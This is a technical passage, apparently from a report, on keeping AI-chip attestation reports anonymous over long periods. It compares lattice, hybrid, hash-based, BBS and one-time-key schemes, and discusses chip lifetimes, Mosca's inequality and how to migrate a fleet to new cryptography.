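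Larger parameters help less if a future attack exploits the lattice's structure. Aaronson recalls asking people, when NIST settled on structured lattices in 2022, why they did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. He now expects the field to fall back on unstructured LWE. The November results give him some support. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, besides the quantum algorithm, Anthropic published three papers that strengthened confidence in the less efficient, unstructured alternative. CIRG adds that Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured schemes, quantum or classical, and considers all this "meaningful evidence" for their security. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

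Removing the structure from the opener's encryption barely changes the ciphertext's size. The structured ciphertext in the 2021 scheme has 22 polynomials and takes about 22 KB. An unstructured one with the same number of unknowns needs 2,560 numbers plus two for the identity, or about 20 KB. Structure makes it more efficient to encrypt many numbers at once, but a chip's identity is only one number. The public matrix would grow to about 52 MB, but the chip could regenerate it piece by piece from a short seed.

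The zero-knowledge proof is the harder part. In the 2021 scheme, the ciphertext also serves as the proof's commitment, but an unstructured ciphertext could not. The chip would need a separate commitment to the same identity, and if that commitment relied on structured LWE, an attacker could break it instead of the ciphertext. Every part of the report that depends on the identity therefore has to hide it as securely as the ciphertext does.

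### Splitting the identity between two schemes

CIRG also encourages hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. Encrypting the whole identity once under each scheme would make matters worse, because an attacker could choose the weaker of the two. The chip should split its identity m into two random shares instead:

m = m₁ + m₂ (mod N),

where N is the number of possible identities. It picks m₁ at random, computes m₂ = m − m₁, and encrypts m₁ under one scheme and m₂ under the other. The opener decrypts both and adds them.

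Suppose N is 100 and chip 7 picks 58 as its first share. The other share is 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. An attacker who has broken only the first scheme sees 58. Every chip has a one in a hundred chance of picking 58, so the attacker learns nothing about which chip signed. For its next report, chip 7 might use 91 and 16, and an attacker who saw only the 91 could not connect it with the 58.

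A security proof would follow the same reasoning:

1. Assume that the attacker has completely broken the second scheme and reads m₂ in every report. This share is uniformly random, whichever chip signed.
2. Replace the encryption of m₁ with an encryption of zero. An attacker who noticed the change could also break the first scheme.
3. Nothing in the two ciphertexts now depends on m, so the attacker can only guess.

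The argument works equally well with the schemes exchanged. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the best advantages anyone can achieve in distinguishing an encrypted share from an encrypted zero, and ε_proof is the best advantage in distinguishing the real zero-knowledge proof from a simulated one, the advantage in telling two chips apart is at most

2·min(ε₁, ε₂) + 2·ε_proof.

The last term can make a hybrid fail unnoticed. The chip still has to prove that both ciphertexts are valid and that the shares add up to the identity in its certificate. Otherwise a dishonest chip could encrypt a random second share and nobody could trace it. Because this proof involves both shares, an attacker who breaks structured LWE could recover m without breaking the second ciphertext if the proof hides the shares with structured LWE commitments. The proof must therefore remain zero-knowledge when either scheme fails, for instance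 by using commitments that hide their contents from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

A designer would also have to show that reports stay anonymous when the attacker can have other reports opened, which the definition of anonymity by Bellare and colleagues allows and the three steps above don't cover. Unless the proof prevents such changes, an attacker might alter one share in an old report, submit the result as a new one and learn something from the opener's answer. The designer would also have to show that the report contains no other chip-dependent data protected by only one assumption. A lattice tag for tracing or revocation, for example, would let an attacker who breaks LWE link the chip's reports, however well the two shares are protected.

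The choice of scheme to pair with the lattice scheme matters as much as the splitting. Internet encryption usually uses elliptic curves, which protect today's traffic if lattices turn out to be weak. They are a poor choice for a long-lived archive because a quantum computer would break them, leaving only the lattice share to protect it. Ordinary computers may threaten them too. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found in deployed cryptography do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. That leaves lattices as the stronger half of such a hybrid. An unstructured lattice would be a better partner than elliptic curves, but a general advance in finding short vectors would weaken both halves.

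HQC is the most promising candidate. It relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in random-looking codes, and NIST has chosen it as a backup for ML-KEM, which uses different mathematics. Its ciphertexts take less than 5 KB at the lowest security level. But HQC works with single bits while the lattice proof works with large numbers, so proving that the two shares fit together could take far more space than the ciphertext. If this proof doubled the size of Jeudy and Sanders's 75.7 KB signature, the archive would grow from 17 to 33 TB, which would still be cheap to store.

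How much this helps depends on whether the two schemes fail independently. If each scheme had a 2 per cent risk of failing each year, a figure invented for illustration, it would have a 28 per cent chance of failing between 2029 and 2045. The chance of both failing would then be about 8 per cent if they were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because an AI system that became much better at cryptanalysis would be used against both code-based and lattice-based schemes.

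### Attestation from hash functions and ciphers alone

A designer who distrusts all these algebraic problems can build anonymous attestation from hash functions and ciphers. Each chip has a random secret key k. The issuer hashes every chip's key, arranges the results as the leaves of a tree in which each node above the leaves is the hash of the two below it, and publishes the root. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the tree has 17 levels. Each report contains a random value r, a tag F(k, r), and a zero-knowledge proof that the key used to compute the tag belongs to some leaf. F is a cipher or a keyed hash.

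For the proof, the chip splits k into random shares held by several imaginary parties and computes the hashes on those shares. It commits to a record of each party's computation, then opens all but one. The unopened record hides one share, which keeps k secret, and a chip that cheats risks having the faulty record opened. The chip repeats this until the chance of cheating successfully is negligible.

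These proofs are long because every AND operation in the hash function adds to their length. SHA-256, a standard hash function, uses about 22,000 AND operations per block, and a report needs about 19 evaluations, for the leaf, the 17 levels and the tag. At one bit per AND operation and 30 repetitions, each signature takes roughly 1.6 MB, or 340 TB for the archive. The estimate leaves out revocation, which adds at least one more evaluation for each expelled chip. With 1,000 chips expelled, the 2024 hash-based EPID has an 11.8 MB signature, only a little over twice the size of the lattice version.

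Hash functions designed for such proofs would shorten them but have had less scrutiny. Anthropic's researchers improved attacks on one of these functions, Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. Their best attack on AES, against a version with 7 of its 10 rounds, ran 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still required the encryption of 2^105 chosen messages. Standard ciphers and hash functions have so far withstood AI cryptanalysis much better than public-key schemes have, and doubling their key length counters known quantum attacks.

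Such a system cannot have an ordinary opener, because that requires encrypting each identity to the opener's public key, and nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from hash functions alone. The issuer could instead keep all 100,000 chip keys and give the opener a copy. To open a report, the opener would compute F(k, r) for each key until one matched the tag, which takes a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A mathematician would have no public key from which to calculate the opener's secret, but a thief who copied the list of keys could unmask the whole archive.

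## Can a report stay anonymous against any future computer?

A report can stay anonymous forever if it contains no information about which chip made it, because no computer can extract information that isn't there. Some signature schemes have this property, called *everlasting anonymity*, and some need only a few hundred bytes per signature. But everlasting anonymity is incompatible with an opener who identifies signers using a short, permanent key. A fleet's operator who wants it must either do without an opener or give the opener a large secret table that can later be destroyed.

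### A value that fits every chip

A scheme has everlasting anonymity if any two chips, i₀ and i₁, produce each possible signature σ on a given report with the same probability:

Pr[i₀ produces σ] = Pr[i₁ produces σ].

*Ring Signature from Bonsai Tree* (2023) recounts that Rivest and colleagues required a signer to stay anonymous even from an attacker with unlimited computing power and any number of that signer's signatures. The definition by Bellare and colleagues, by contrast, limits the attacker's running time. Anonymity has to hold across many reports because an attacker may be able to link them. If each chip put a permanent random label in its reports, a single report would not reveal which chip made it, but two with the same label would come from the same chip.

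Some schemes allow a tiny difference between the two probabilities, as the original DAA does when it masks its credential. This is acceptable as long as the differences add up to a negligible amount over the whole archive.

The standard tool for hiding a number m in this way is the *Pedersen commitment*, which pairing-based EPID uses to mask a chip's secret at enrolment. The chip picks a random r and publishes

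C = g^m · h^r,

where g and h are public elements and nobody knows the discrete logarithm of h with respect to g. In the earlier toy group, which keeps only remainders after division by 23, let g = 2 and h = 3. Chip 7 picks r = 5 and gets C = 8. Chip 4 would get the same 8 with r = 4, and chip 0 with r = 10. Each of the 11 possible values of m has exactly one r that gives 8. The chip picks every r with equal probability, so even an attacker who lists all 11 pairs can't tell which one it used.

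The disadvantage is that C doesn't commit the chip to m forever. Anyone who discovers that 3 = 2^8 can calculate all 11 pairs and claim that C contains whichever number suits them. No commitment can both hide m perfectly and bind the chip to it perfectly, because a value that fits every m can't also prove which one the chip chose.

### Why an ordinary opener makes this impossible

Chow, Zhang and Zhang, in *Real Hidden Identity-Based Signatures*, write the opener's task as

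Open(gpk, ok, m, σ) → ID,

leaving aside a proof that the opener also outputs. Here gpk is the group's public key, ok is the opening key, m is the report's content and σ is its signature. If these inputs are enough to identify the chip, an attacker with unlimited computing power can do it without knowing ok:

1. The attacker runs the public key-generation program with every possible random input until it outputs the fleet's public key. The same run also outputs an opening key, ok′, which may differ from the real one.
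2. A chip signs using the public key and a credential from the issuer, so it would produce the same reports whether the opener held ok or ok′. Honest reports must open correctly in both cases, so ok′ works too.
3. The attacker opens the whole archive with ok′.

A longer key slows the search but never makes it impossible. The conflict also follows from the definition, because if two chips could have produced the same signature with the same probability, the opener can only guess between them.

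The argument fails if the chips and the opener share secrets that the public key does not determine, but these secrets have to be large. There are 100,000! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100,000) ways to match one day's 100,000 reports with the 100,000 chips. Under everlasting anonymity, all of them are equally likely to an attacker. To identify the right one, the opener needs about 1.5 million bits of secret information per day. That comes to about 415 MB for all 2,190 days, compared with 64 bytes for the opening key in the 2004 pairing scheme on a modern curve.

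### Doing without an opener

If the verifier only needs to know that a genuine chip made each report, the designer can keep the membership proof and leave out the opener. Ring signatures work this way, and many have unconditional anonymity. *Ring Signature from Bonsai Tree* notes that nearly all of these schemes rely on treating a hash function as perfectly random, and argues that a proof without this idealisation would be more reassuring for long-term anonymity.

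A verifier who wants to count busy chips must also stop one chip from being counted as many, which rate-limited tokens can do. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version with everlasting anonymity. A user receives a "dispenser" that can produce up to k tokens and may use at most N of them in any one context. Exceeding N reveals the user's identity. For the hypothetical fleet, k would be 2,190, each day would be a context, and N would be 1.

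Electronic cash has long used similar algebra to catch people who spend a coin twice. Suppose chip 7 has a secret random number s = 5 for today. Each report must include the answer 7 + c·s, calculated modulo 11, where c is a challenge derived from the report. If c is 2, the answer is 17, or 6 modulo 11. Every identity from 0 to 10 fits that answer with some value of s, so the report stays anonymous. If the chip files a second report the same day with c = 3, the answer is 22, or 0 modulo 11. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives s = 0 − 6 = −6, or 5 modulo 11. The identity is then 6 − 2·5 = −4, or 7 modulo 11.

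For everlasting anonymity, s must be a new, truly random number every day. If the chip calculated all its daily numbers from one short secret, an attacker with unlimited computing power could find that secret. Some parameters therefore have to grow with k, but in the scheme by Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues, the work needed to produce each token does not depend on k.

These tokens identify chips that report too often, but they don't help an inspector find out whose chip sent a single report of forbidden activity.

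### A table that the opener can destroy

The simplest scheme with a table dates from 1991, when Chaum and van Heyst introduced group signatures. They proposed giving each member a list of keys to use once each and publishing all the public keys in random order. Each chip in the hypothetical fleet would need 2,190 key pairs, and the manufacturer would publish 219 million public keys. The opener would keep a secret table listing which chip received each key. With 17 bits per chip number, the table would take up about 465 MB, close to the theoretical minimum.

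A future attacker could calculate every private key from its public key and still learn nothing about the chips, because each key was chosen independently at random. Once everyone who holds a copy of the table has destroyed it, the reports are anonymous forever, even if a rival state has the whole archive. The opener could also destroy the table one day's entries at a time. Destroying the ordinary membership table of the 2004 scheme would be less effective, because an attacker could still link each chip's reports to one another.

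Chow and colleagues consider such lists a liability. A secret list of members is a valuable target and, because of its size, may be less well protected than a key. An issuer that holds the list can also refuse to help the opener. They therefore prefer schemes in which the opener needs only its key. Their argument is good for short-lived signatures, but for a long-lived archive, a list has the advantage that the opener can destroy it. Destroying an opening key doesn't give the same protection, because an attacker can recompute it from the public key at any time.

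The table must also reach the opener by a route that nobody can record and decrypt later. Someone could carry it on a drive, but sending it over a link protected by elliptic-curve cryptography would not be safe.

The table could be misleading if a chip signs with another chip's keys. For example, a smuggled accelerator could use keys issued to a chip that sits idle in a warehouse. Its report would pass verification, and the opener would accuse the wrong owner. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (Truderung, 2025) describes the same problem in elections, where a voter can log in as A and cast a ballot with B's anonymous credential. A group of voters could do this to discredit the election, since nobody could tell whether they or the registration office were at fault.

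Truderung's remedy is a Pedersen commitment to the voter's identity. The registrar publishes

ρ = g^ID · h^t

next to the voter's public key, gives the random number t to the voter and then deletes it. When the voter casts a ballot, the server uses t to check that ρ matches the person who logged in. Everlasting privacy then depends on the registrar, the server, the voter's own software and any second device used to check the ballot all keeping t secret, and on everyone but the voter forgetting it.

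A chip fleet could copy this check by having an intake server verify each chip's permanent hardware key before accepting a report. But the server could then link every report to the chip that sent it, and would have to delete those links every day for six years. The fleet could instead rely on each chip's security processor to keep its keys on the chip, but this fails if someone extracts them.

Commitments would also make a leaked table weaker evidence once someone can compute discrete logarithms. That person could find a t that connects any commitment to any chip, just as C = 8 in the toy example fits both chip 7 and chip 4. An owner accused from a leaked table in 2045 could then say that someone had made up the entry, unless the accuser could show that it was older than the break.

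### What a BBS proof hides

BBS is the best-documented credential with everlasting anonymity. It is named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, and uses the credential from their 2004 group signature but omits the encrypted copy for the opener. The Internet Research Task Force is preparing a specification, which was still a draft at revision 10 in January 2026.

Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2025), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, describe how an issuer signs a list of messages, which for a chip might include its model and a secret number. The issuer combines the messages into one group element B, picks a number e and uses its secret key x to compute

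A = B^(1/(e+x)).

The pair (A, e) is the credential. For each report, the chip picks new random numbers r₁ and r₂ and computes

A′ = A^(r₁·r₂), D = B^r₂, B′ = D^r₁ · A′^(−e).

The verifier uses a pairing to check that B′ = A′^x, which requires only the issuer's public key. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the chip built these values from a valid credential.

Whichever credential the chip started with, A′ and D are independent random elements, and B′ depends only on A′ and the issuer's key. For any other valid credential in the fleet, exactly one choice of r₁ and r₂ would have given the same three values. Even an attacker who can compute every discrete logarithm and has stolen the issuer's key therefore learns nothing about which credential the chip used, though they could forge new credentials. The proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden message, which is about the same size as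 the 2004 group signature. With that older scheme, an attacker who computes two discrete logarithms can identify the signer of every signature.

This guarantee depends on how the chip generates its random numbers. Looker and colleagues recommend using a generator that expands a single random seed, partly because someone who controls the random numbers could use them to leak data. A manufacturer could identify its chips this way by programming them to retry r₁ and r₂ until a secret function of the proof gives the chip's 17-bit number. A seeded generator leaves less room for this. But if a 256-bit seed produces all the random numbers in a proof, an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the seed by trial and error and recover the credential. The anonymity would then depend on the generator's cipher, which is much safer than depending on an elliptic curve but not everlasting in the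 strict sense.

The rest of the report can also identify the chip. Looker and colleagues warn that an issuer could sign one small group's credentials with a separate key, so that every proof reveals which group it came from. If a manufacturer used a different key for each large customer, each proof would identify the customer. Chips should therefore check that the whole fleet uses the same issuer key.

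### Pseudonyms for a limited number of uses

With BBS proofs alone, a verifier can't tell when one chip has filed two reports on the same day. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) adds pseudonyms to fix this. The basic version works like DAA with a named base. The chip hashes the name of a context, such as the date, to a group element P and publishes P^s, where s is the chip's secret. This version shares DAA's weakness, since computing one discrete logarithm exposes all of the chip's reports.

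This weakness drew criticism when the drafts' authors presented their work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, in March 2025. A W3C mailing-list summary called everlasting unlinkability for pseudonyms a high priority. The following month, Greg Bernstein described a suggested solution in W3C's *Data Integrity* minutes of 25 April 2025, which was to use a list of secrets instead of one. In the current draft, the chip has N secrets and publishes

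P^(s₀ + s₁·z + s₂·z² + … + s_(N−1)·z^(N−1)),

where z is a number that anyone can compute from the context's name. The exponent is a polynomial in z, and each pseudonym reveals at most one of its values.

Suppose two chips each have two secrets, with arithmetic modulo 11. One has s₀ = 4 and s₁ = 3, and the other has s₀ = 1 and s₁ = 5. An attacker computes the logarithms of all their pseudonyms and gets these exponents, listed in random order:

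| Day | z | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 7 and 6 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0 and 10 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 2 and 5 |

After Tuesday, the attacker can't tell whether Monday's 7 belongs with Tuesday's 0 or 10, because a straight line passes through any two points. The line from 7 through 10 reaches 13 on Wednesday, or 2 modulo 11, which is on Wednesday's list. The line from 7 through 0 reaches -7, or 4 modulo 11, which isn't on the list. So the attacker knows that 7, 10 and 2 belong to the same chip.

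In general, N secrets protect pseudonyms in N contexts, because a polynomial with N coefficients can take any combination of values at N points. Kalos and Bernstein call this "limited" everlasting unlinkability. Their text gives the limit as fewer than N contexts in one place and up to N in another, and does not yet include a proof. The algebra supports the higher limit, but one spare secret would cover N contexts under either limit and adds only 32 bytes to each report.

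A chip that reports daily for six years would need 2,190 secrets. Each secret adds 32 bytes to every proof, so a report would take up about 70 KB and the archive about 15 TB, nearly as much as with lattice group signatures. Issuing a new credential with 32 new secrets every month would reduce these sizes to about 1.4 KB per report and 300 GB for the archive. The issuer doesn't have to learn the secrets, because the IRTF's companion draft on blind signing lets the chip send a statistically hiding commitment to them instead.

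These pseudonyms could also support an opener that keeps a table of the chips' secrets. Kalos and Bernstein give the example of a safety monitor who must track purchases of hazardous chemicals. The buyer uses a different pseudonym with each vendor but reveals its secret to the monitor, who can then link the purchases. Each chip could deposit its secrets with the opener in the same way. The opener would check them against the commitment that the issuer signed, so a chip could not deposit false ones. To open a report, the opener would compute that day's pseudonym for each of the 100,000 chips and look for a match, which would take a few minutes at most. The deposited secrets would fill about 7 GB, and the opener could destroy each month's set when it was no longer needed. A dishonest owner could still move a whole credential to another chip, so the security processor would have to prevent that.

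### The membership proof can expire

A membership proof only has to resist forgery while verifiers rely on it, so a designer can combine hiding that never fails with a proof that rests on today's assumptions. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues deliberately chose this approach for their pairing-based tokens. A quantum computer could forge new tokens but couldn't link stored ones. The team judged that using lattices instead would be "rather inefficient". Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen (2026) have since published a lattice-based construction in *Lattice-Based Rate-Limited Tokens in the Random Oracle Model*.

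After the warnings of late 2026, pairings are a questionable choice even for a proof that only has to last a day. The BBS draft uses BLS12-381, the curve that Buterin no longer considers comfortably safe. If someone can already compute discrete logarithms on it, they can derive the issuer's secret key from its public key with one computation and create credentials for chips that don't exist. The archive would stay anonymous, but the verifier would count those chips as real.

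The one-time keys from 1991 avoid this problem because they work with any signature scheme, including NIST's post-quantum standards. With ML-DSA-44, a public key and a signature together take about 3.7 KB, so the archive would need about 820 GB, a twentieth of what the smallest lattice group signatures would need. The scheme would also be much easier to run on a small security processor because the chip wouldn't have to compute a zero-knowledge proof. The chip would need to store only about 70 KB of random seeds, one for each key.

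No published design is ready for an AI chip fleet. One-time keys come closest, but the manufacturer must prepare a lifetime's supply for each chip and publish new lists whenever chips join the fleet. Truderung's scheme is for voters who cast one ballot, and reusing the same reference in daily reports would link those reports. BBS with deposited secrets would suit a growing fleet better, but the combination has no published security proof.

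## What happens when chips outlast their cryptography?

An accelerator that joins the hypothetical fleet in January 2027 could still be running in the mid-2030s, after someone has broken its original cryptography. New firmware can give the chip a better signature scheme, but it can't protect reports the chip has already sent. Some of the chip's cryptography is also built into the silicon and can't be updated. The most important decisions about long-term anonymity therefore come before the chip is bought.

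### How long accelerators stay in service

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years covers only the time an accelerator remains useful for frontier development. Owners keep their hardware longer, as their accounts show. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft and Alphabet each extended the period over which they depreciate servers from four years to six. Meta moved to five and a half years in 2025. But Amazon cut the period from six years to five for some of its servers that year because AI technology was changing so quickly.

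A chip can also stay in use after its book value reaches zero. Microsoft's cloud business kept its machines with NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, in service until 2025. Late that year, Google said its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI accelerators it designs, were still in full use.

Hardware faults will not quickly remove most of a fleet's chips either. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta ran 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs for 54 days and counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. Many such faults need only a restart or a repair, so the rate of permanent failure is probably much lower. Even if 9 per cent of the remaining chips failed permanently every year, 57,000 of the hypothetical fleet's 100,000 would still work after six years and 39,000 after ten.

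Resale can extend a chip's life further. A second owner may run the chip in another country and never install the manufacturer's updates, and the manufacturer may stop writing updates for that model before the last owner retires the chip.

### What an update can reach

Boot code in an accelerator's read-only memory checks the firmware's signature against a public key, or a hash of one, that the manufacturer fused into the chip. The table shows how this limits switching to another signature scheme.

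| Part of the chip | Can it change after manufacture? | Consequence for a new scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fused identity secret | No | The chip must prove who it is with its old identity |
| Boot code in read-only memory | No | The chip accepts only firmware signatures that this code can check |
| Attestation firmware | Yes, if the manufacturer signs a new version | The new scheme can go here if it fits |
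| Group credential in rewritable storage | Yes | The issuer can replace it |
| Arithmetic circuits | No | Circuits for one curve or modulus may not help with another |
| Security processor's working memory | No | A lattice proof may not fit |

Other security hardware is harder to update. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) examines the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, whose maker can't update its firmware after programming it. When researchers found a flaw in the YubiKey's security chip in 2024, owners who wanted it fixed in hardware had to replace the whole key, and those who want post-quantum algorithms will have to do so again. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), most TPMs more than a couple of years old are similarly limited, supporting only 2048-bit RSA and P-256, the curve that Schneier's source says is broken.

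Garrett still argues for keeping such hardware. Extracting a private key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key inside a TPM may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. This argument works for a key that proves a device is genuine, because the attacker gains only one device per key. It doesn't work for the opening key of the 2004 group signature, because computing two discrete logarithms exposes every chip in the archive.

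Old boot code can also endanger stored reports. Suppose a chip signs reports with a lattice-based EPID, but its boot code checks firmware with an elliptic-curve signature. An attacker who can forge that signature and has access to the chip can install firmware that reads out the secret s. The attacker can then use s to test every tag in the archive and find the chip's old reports without solving any lattice problem. The 2021 lattice group signature would resist this attack, because a stolen signing key does not reveal what a chip signed earlier.

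DICE, the standard AMD names in its datasheet, offers a partial defence. The boot code hashes the firmware, mixes the hash with the fused secret and passes on the result, so forged firmware receives a different value from the genuine version. If the chip derives s from that value, the forged firmware can't compute s. But every legitimate update also changes the value, so the chip has to enrol again.

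### Post-quantum support in current roots of trust

A chip's *root of trust* is the part that anchors its identity and checks its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Its first version checks firmware with elliptic-curve signatures on P-384 and can also check signatures made with LMS, a scheme built from hash functions. The second version includes a circuit for ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice signature scheme. A root of trust is part of the silicon, so existing chips with the first version can't be upgraded to the second.

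Standards bodies have been adding the same algorithms to the protocols used with the chip. SPDM, which a server uses to request measurements from its GPUs, gained post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4, and the TPM's standards body has been working on support for them in TPM 2.0. NVIDIA's H100 signs its reports with P-384, one of the two elliptic curves that the NSA still accepts in its December advisory.

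These designs support only ordinary signatures, which identify the chip, and their new circuits would help little with a group signature. An ML-DSA circuit multiplies polynomials of degree 256 modulo 8,380,417, a 23-bit number. The 2021 group signature uses degree 128 and a modulus near 2^64, so most of its arithmetic would have to run in software on a slow security processor.

Chaum and van Heyst's one-time keys from 1991 could use the circuit as it is, because each report carries an ordinary signature. Caliptra implements ML-DSA-87, the largest version, whose public key and signature together take about 7.2 KB. The hypothetical archive would then need about 1.6 TB, twice as much as with ML-DSA-44 but only about a tenth of the 17 TB needed for the most compact lattice group signature.

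The chip also has to be able to accept replacement algorithms. NIST uses the term *crypto agility* for the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware while keeping systems secure and running. The NSA (2026) tells buyers that this requires spare processing power and memory. To leave room for a scheme like the 2021 group signature, a designer might provide a megabyte of protected memory, even if the first scheme needs only a few kilobytes.

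### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing problem to one line. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years migration takes, and z the number of years until a break. Data is at risk if

x + y > z.

The old scheme signs its last report y years from now, and that report must stay anonymous for another x years. If the scheme is broken z years from now and z is less than x + y, the break exposes at least that report. If z is less than x, the break also exposes the reports that chips are signing today, and even an immediate migration could not protect them.

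Suppose the hypothetical fleet starts using a pairing-based group signature in January 2027. In one plan, the manufacturer has a new scheme ready in firmware after two years. In the other, the chips can't run a new scheme, and the owners replace them after six years. Every chip uses the old scheme until the changeover. The last column assumes someone breaks the old scheme in January 2035, a date chosen only for illustration.

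| Years each report must stay anonymous | Years until the changeover | Earliest harmless date for a break | Reports exposed too early by a break in January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | January 2034 | None |
| 5 | 6 | January 2038 | About 110 million of 219 million |
| 10 | 2 | January 2039 | All 73 million |
| 10 | 6 | January 2043 | All 219 million |

With a five-year secrecy period, reports from before January 2030 are no longer sensitive when the break comes. Reports from 2030 to 2032 still are, and the last one loses its anonymity almost three years too soon. A firmware update in 2029 would have prevented this.

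With a ten-year period, even the first report has to stay anonymous until January 2037. The quick migration only reduces the number of exposed reports from 219 million to 73 million. An owner who needs ten years of anonymity and can't rule out a break in 2035 should therefore not use the pairing scheme, even temporarily.

The inequality depends on z, which nobody knows. For BN254, z may already be zero. For larger curves, a cautious planner would set z by the earliest break that can't be ruled out, counting a break from when it first succeeds, even in secret, rather than from when it is announced. If a credential has everlasting anonymity and no opener, z is infinite for the identity, and migration only has to happen before forgery becomes possible.

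Planners also tend to underestimate y. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's address records. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, after they had received guidance and a pilot to practise on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST still finds federal domains without it. In a chip fleet, the slowest owner matters more than the average, because a chip that never migrates has a y equal to the rest of its working life.

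### Why old reports stay as they were

A new scheme brings a new group public key, new credentials and a new opening key. But an attacker who breaks the 2004 pairing scheme can still compute the old opening key from the old public key and use it on stored reports. Deleting the old credentials from the chips would not prevent this.

An archive holder could re-encrypt its copy with a post-quantum cipher, which would hinder later thieves. This would not protect copies taken earlier, or stop the holder itself from identifying the chips.

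### Moving a fleet to a new group

If the chips can run a new scheme, the changeover could proceed as follows:

1. Every verifier installs software that can check both schemes.
2. The manufacturer sends out firmware that contains the new scheme, signed in the way the boot code expects.
3. The issuer sets up a new group and publishes its public key.
4. Each chip proves with its old identity key that it is genuine and receives a credential for the new group.
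5. On a fixed date, the chips start signing with the new scheme and the verifiers stop accepting the old one.

Verifiers have to support a new signature algorithm before signers switch to it, because a signature they can't check is useless. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found this problem in the system US phone carriers use to sign caller ID. A September 2025 revision allowed the carriers' certificates to use P-384. But the signature on each call still has to use P-256, so the new certificates don't help until every carrier's equipment can handle a second algorithm.

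The last step, retiring the old scheme, matters as much. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only once no vulnerable root remains in use. If a verifier kept accepting the old scheme for a few late owners, a forger could use it to fake attestations for chips that don't exist, long after all the genuine chips had moved to the new one.

Step 4 relies on the old identity key only during enrolment, so an elliptic-curve key is good enough as long as nobody can forge its signatures. Once somebody can, the issuer can't tell a genuine chip from an impostor over a network, and a technician may have to visit each machine. Operators should therefore enrol their fleets in the next group before then, even if they don't plan to use that group for years.

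The encryption around enrolment has to last much longer than the identity check. Suppose each chip generates a new batch of one-time keys and sends the public halves to the issuer. An eavesdropper who records the connection and decrypts it in 2040 learns which keys belong to which chip, and can name the signer of every report in the archive. With a lattice group signature, the same recording would give the eavesdropper the membership table, which could be used to name signers once someone breaks the opener's encryption. Masked enrolment, as in the pairing-based EPID, reveals much less. In all cases, the chip should use post-quantum encryption for this exchange, which the firmware can provide even if the fused identity uses older cryptography.

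Each chip also needs a fresh secret for the new group. If a chip reused its EPID secret f in a lattice version, an attacker who later computed f from an old pseudonym could recognise the chip's new tags as well.

Attaching both an old and a new signature to each report would also harm anonymity. Operators often do this during ordinary migrations so that every recipient can check at least one signature. But an attacker could attack the weaker signature, as with an identity encrypted whole under two schemes, so a report with a pairing signature and a lattice signature is no more anonymous than one with the pairing signature alone.

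### How a changeover shrinks the crowd

A signature's format shows whether the chip that made it uses the old or the new scheme, so during a gradual changeover each chip is anonymous only among chips using the same scheme. That group is small for the first chips to switch and for the last.

Suppose one owner volunteers 500 chips to test the new scheme in January 2029. Every report in the new format that month comes from that owner. Even if the signatures are flawless, anyone who has read about the trial knows who owns the chips that produced those reports. Each archived report can still be narrowed down to those 500 chips, no matter how many chips join the new group later.

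By the end of the year, 99,000 chips have moved to the new format and 1,000 have not. A single company owns 800 of those 1,000, so a report in the old format now has an 80 per cent chance of coming from that company, before anyone has broken any cryptography. In 2027, the chance for a report was 0.8 per cent, assuming the company owned no other chips in the fleet. The remaining 1,000 may also include smuggled chips whose owners avoid contact with the manufacturer, so an honest company that updates late could come under suspicion.

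The small group at the end does not make the old scheme's earlier reports less anonymous. A report from 2027 still has 100,000 possible signers, because all of them belonged to the group when the report was signed.

Switching every chip on the same date avoids most of this. The chips could enrol at different times over several months and keep signing with the old scheme until that date. The first chips to enrol would get better protection a few months later than they could have, so this suits a planned migration better than an emergency. If someone has just broken the old scheme, operators should stop using it at once and either accept small crowds or stop reporting until enough chips are ready.

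Firmware versions can divide the crowd in the same way, even if the signature scheme doesn't change. Reports in the hypothetical fleet contain firmware measurements, so if one owner installs an update a week before the others, that owner's reports stand out for that week. The chip could prove that its firmware is on an approved list without revealing which version it runs. This would make the zero-knowledge proof more complex, but owners could update at their own pace without standing out.

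Some chips will be unable to switch to newer cryptography. Their servers could instead contain a small, replaceable signing module that checks the accelerator's old attestation locally and files an anonymous report on its behalf. This would solve the anonymity problem for old chips, because the old signature would never leave the server and the archive would contain only the module's signature. But the module would still have to trust the accelerator's old identity key, so someone who can forge that key's signatures could connect the module to a fake accelerator.

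### The deadlines

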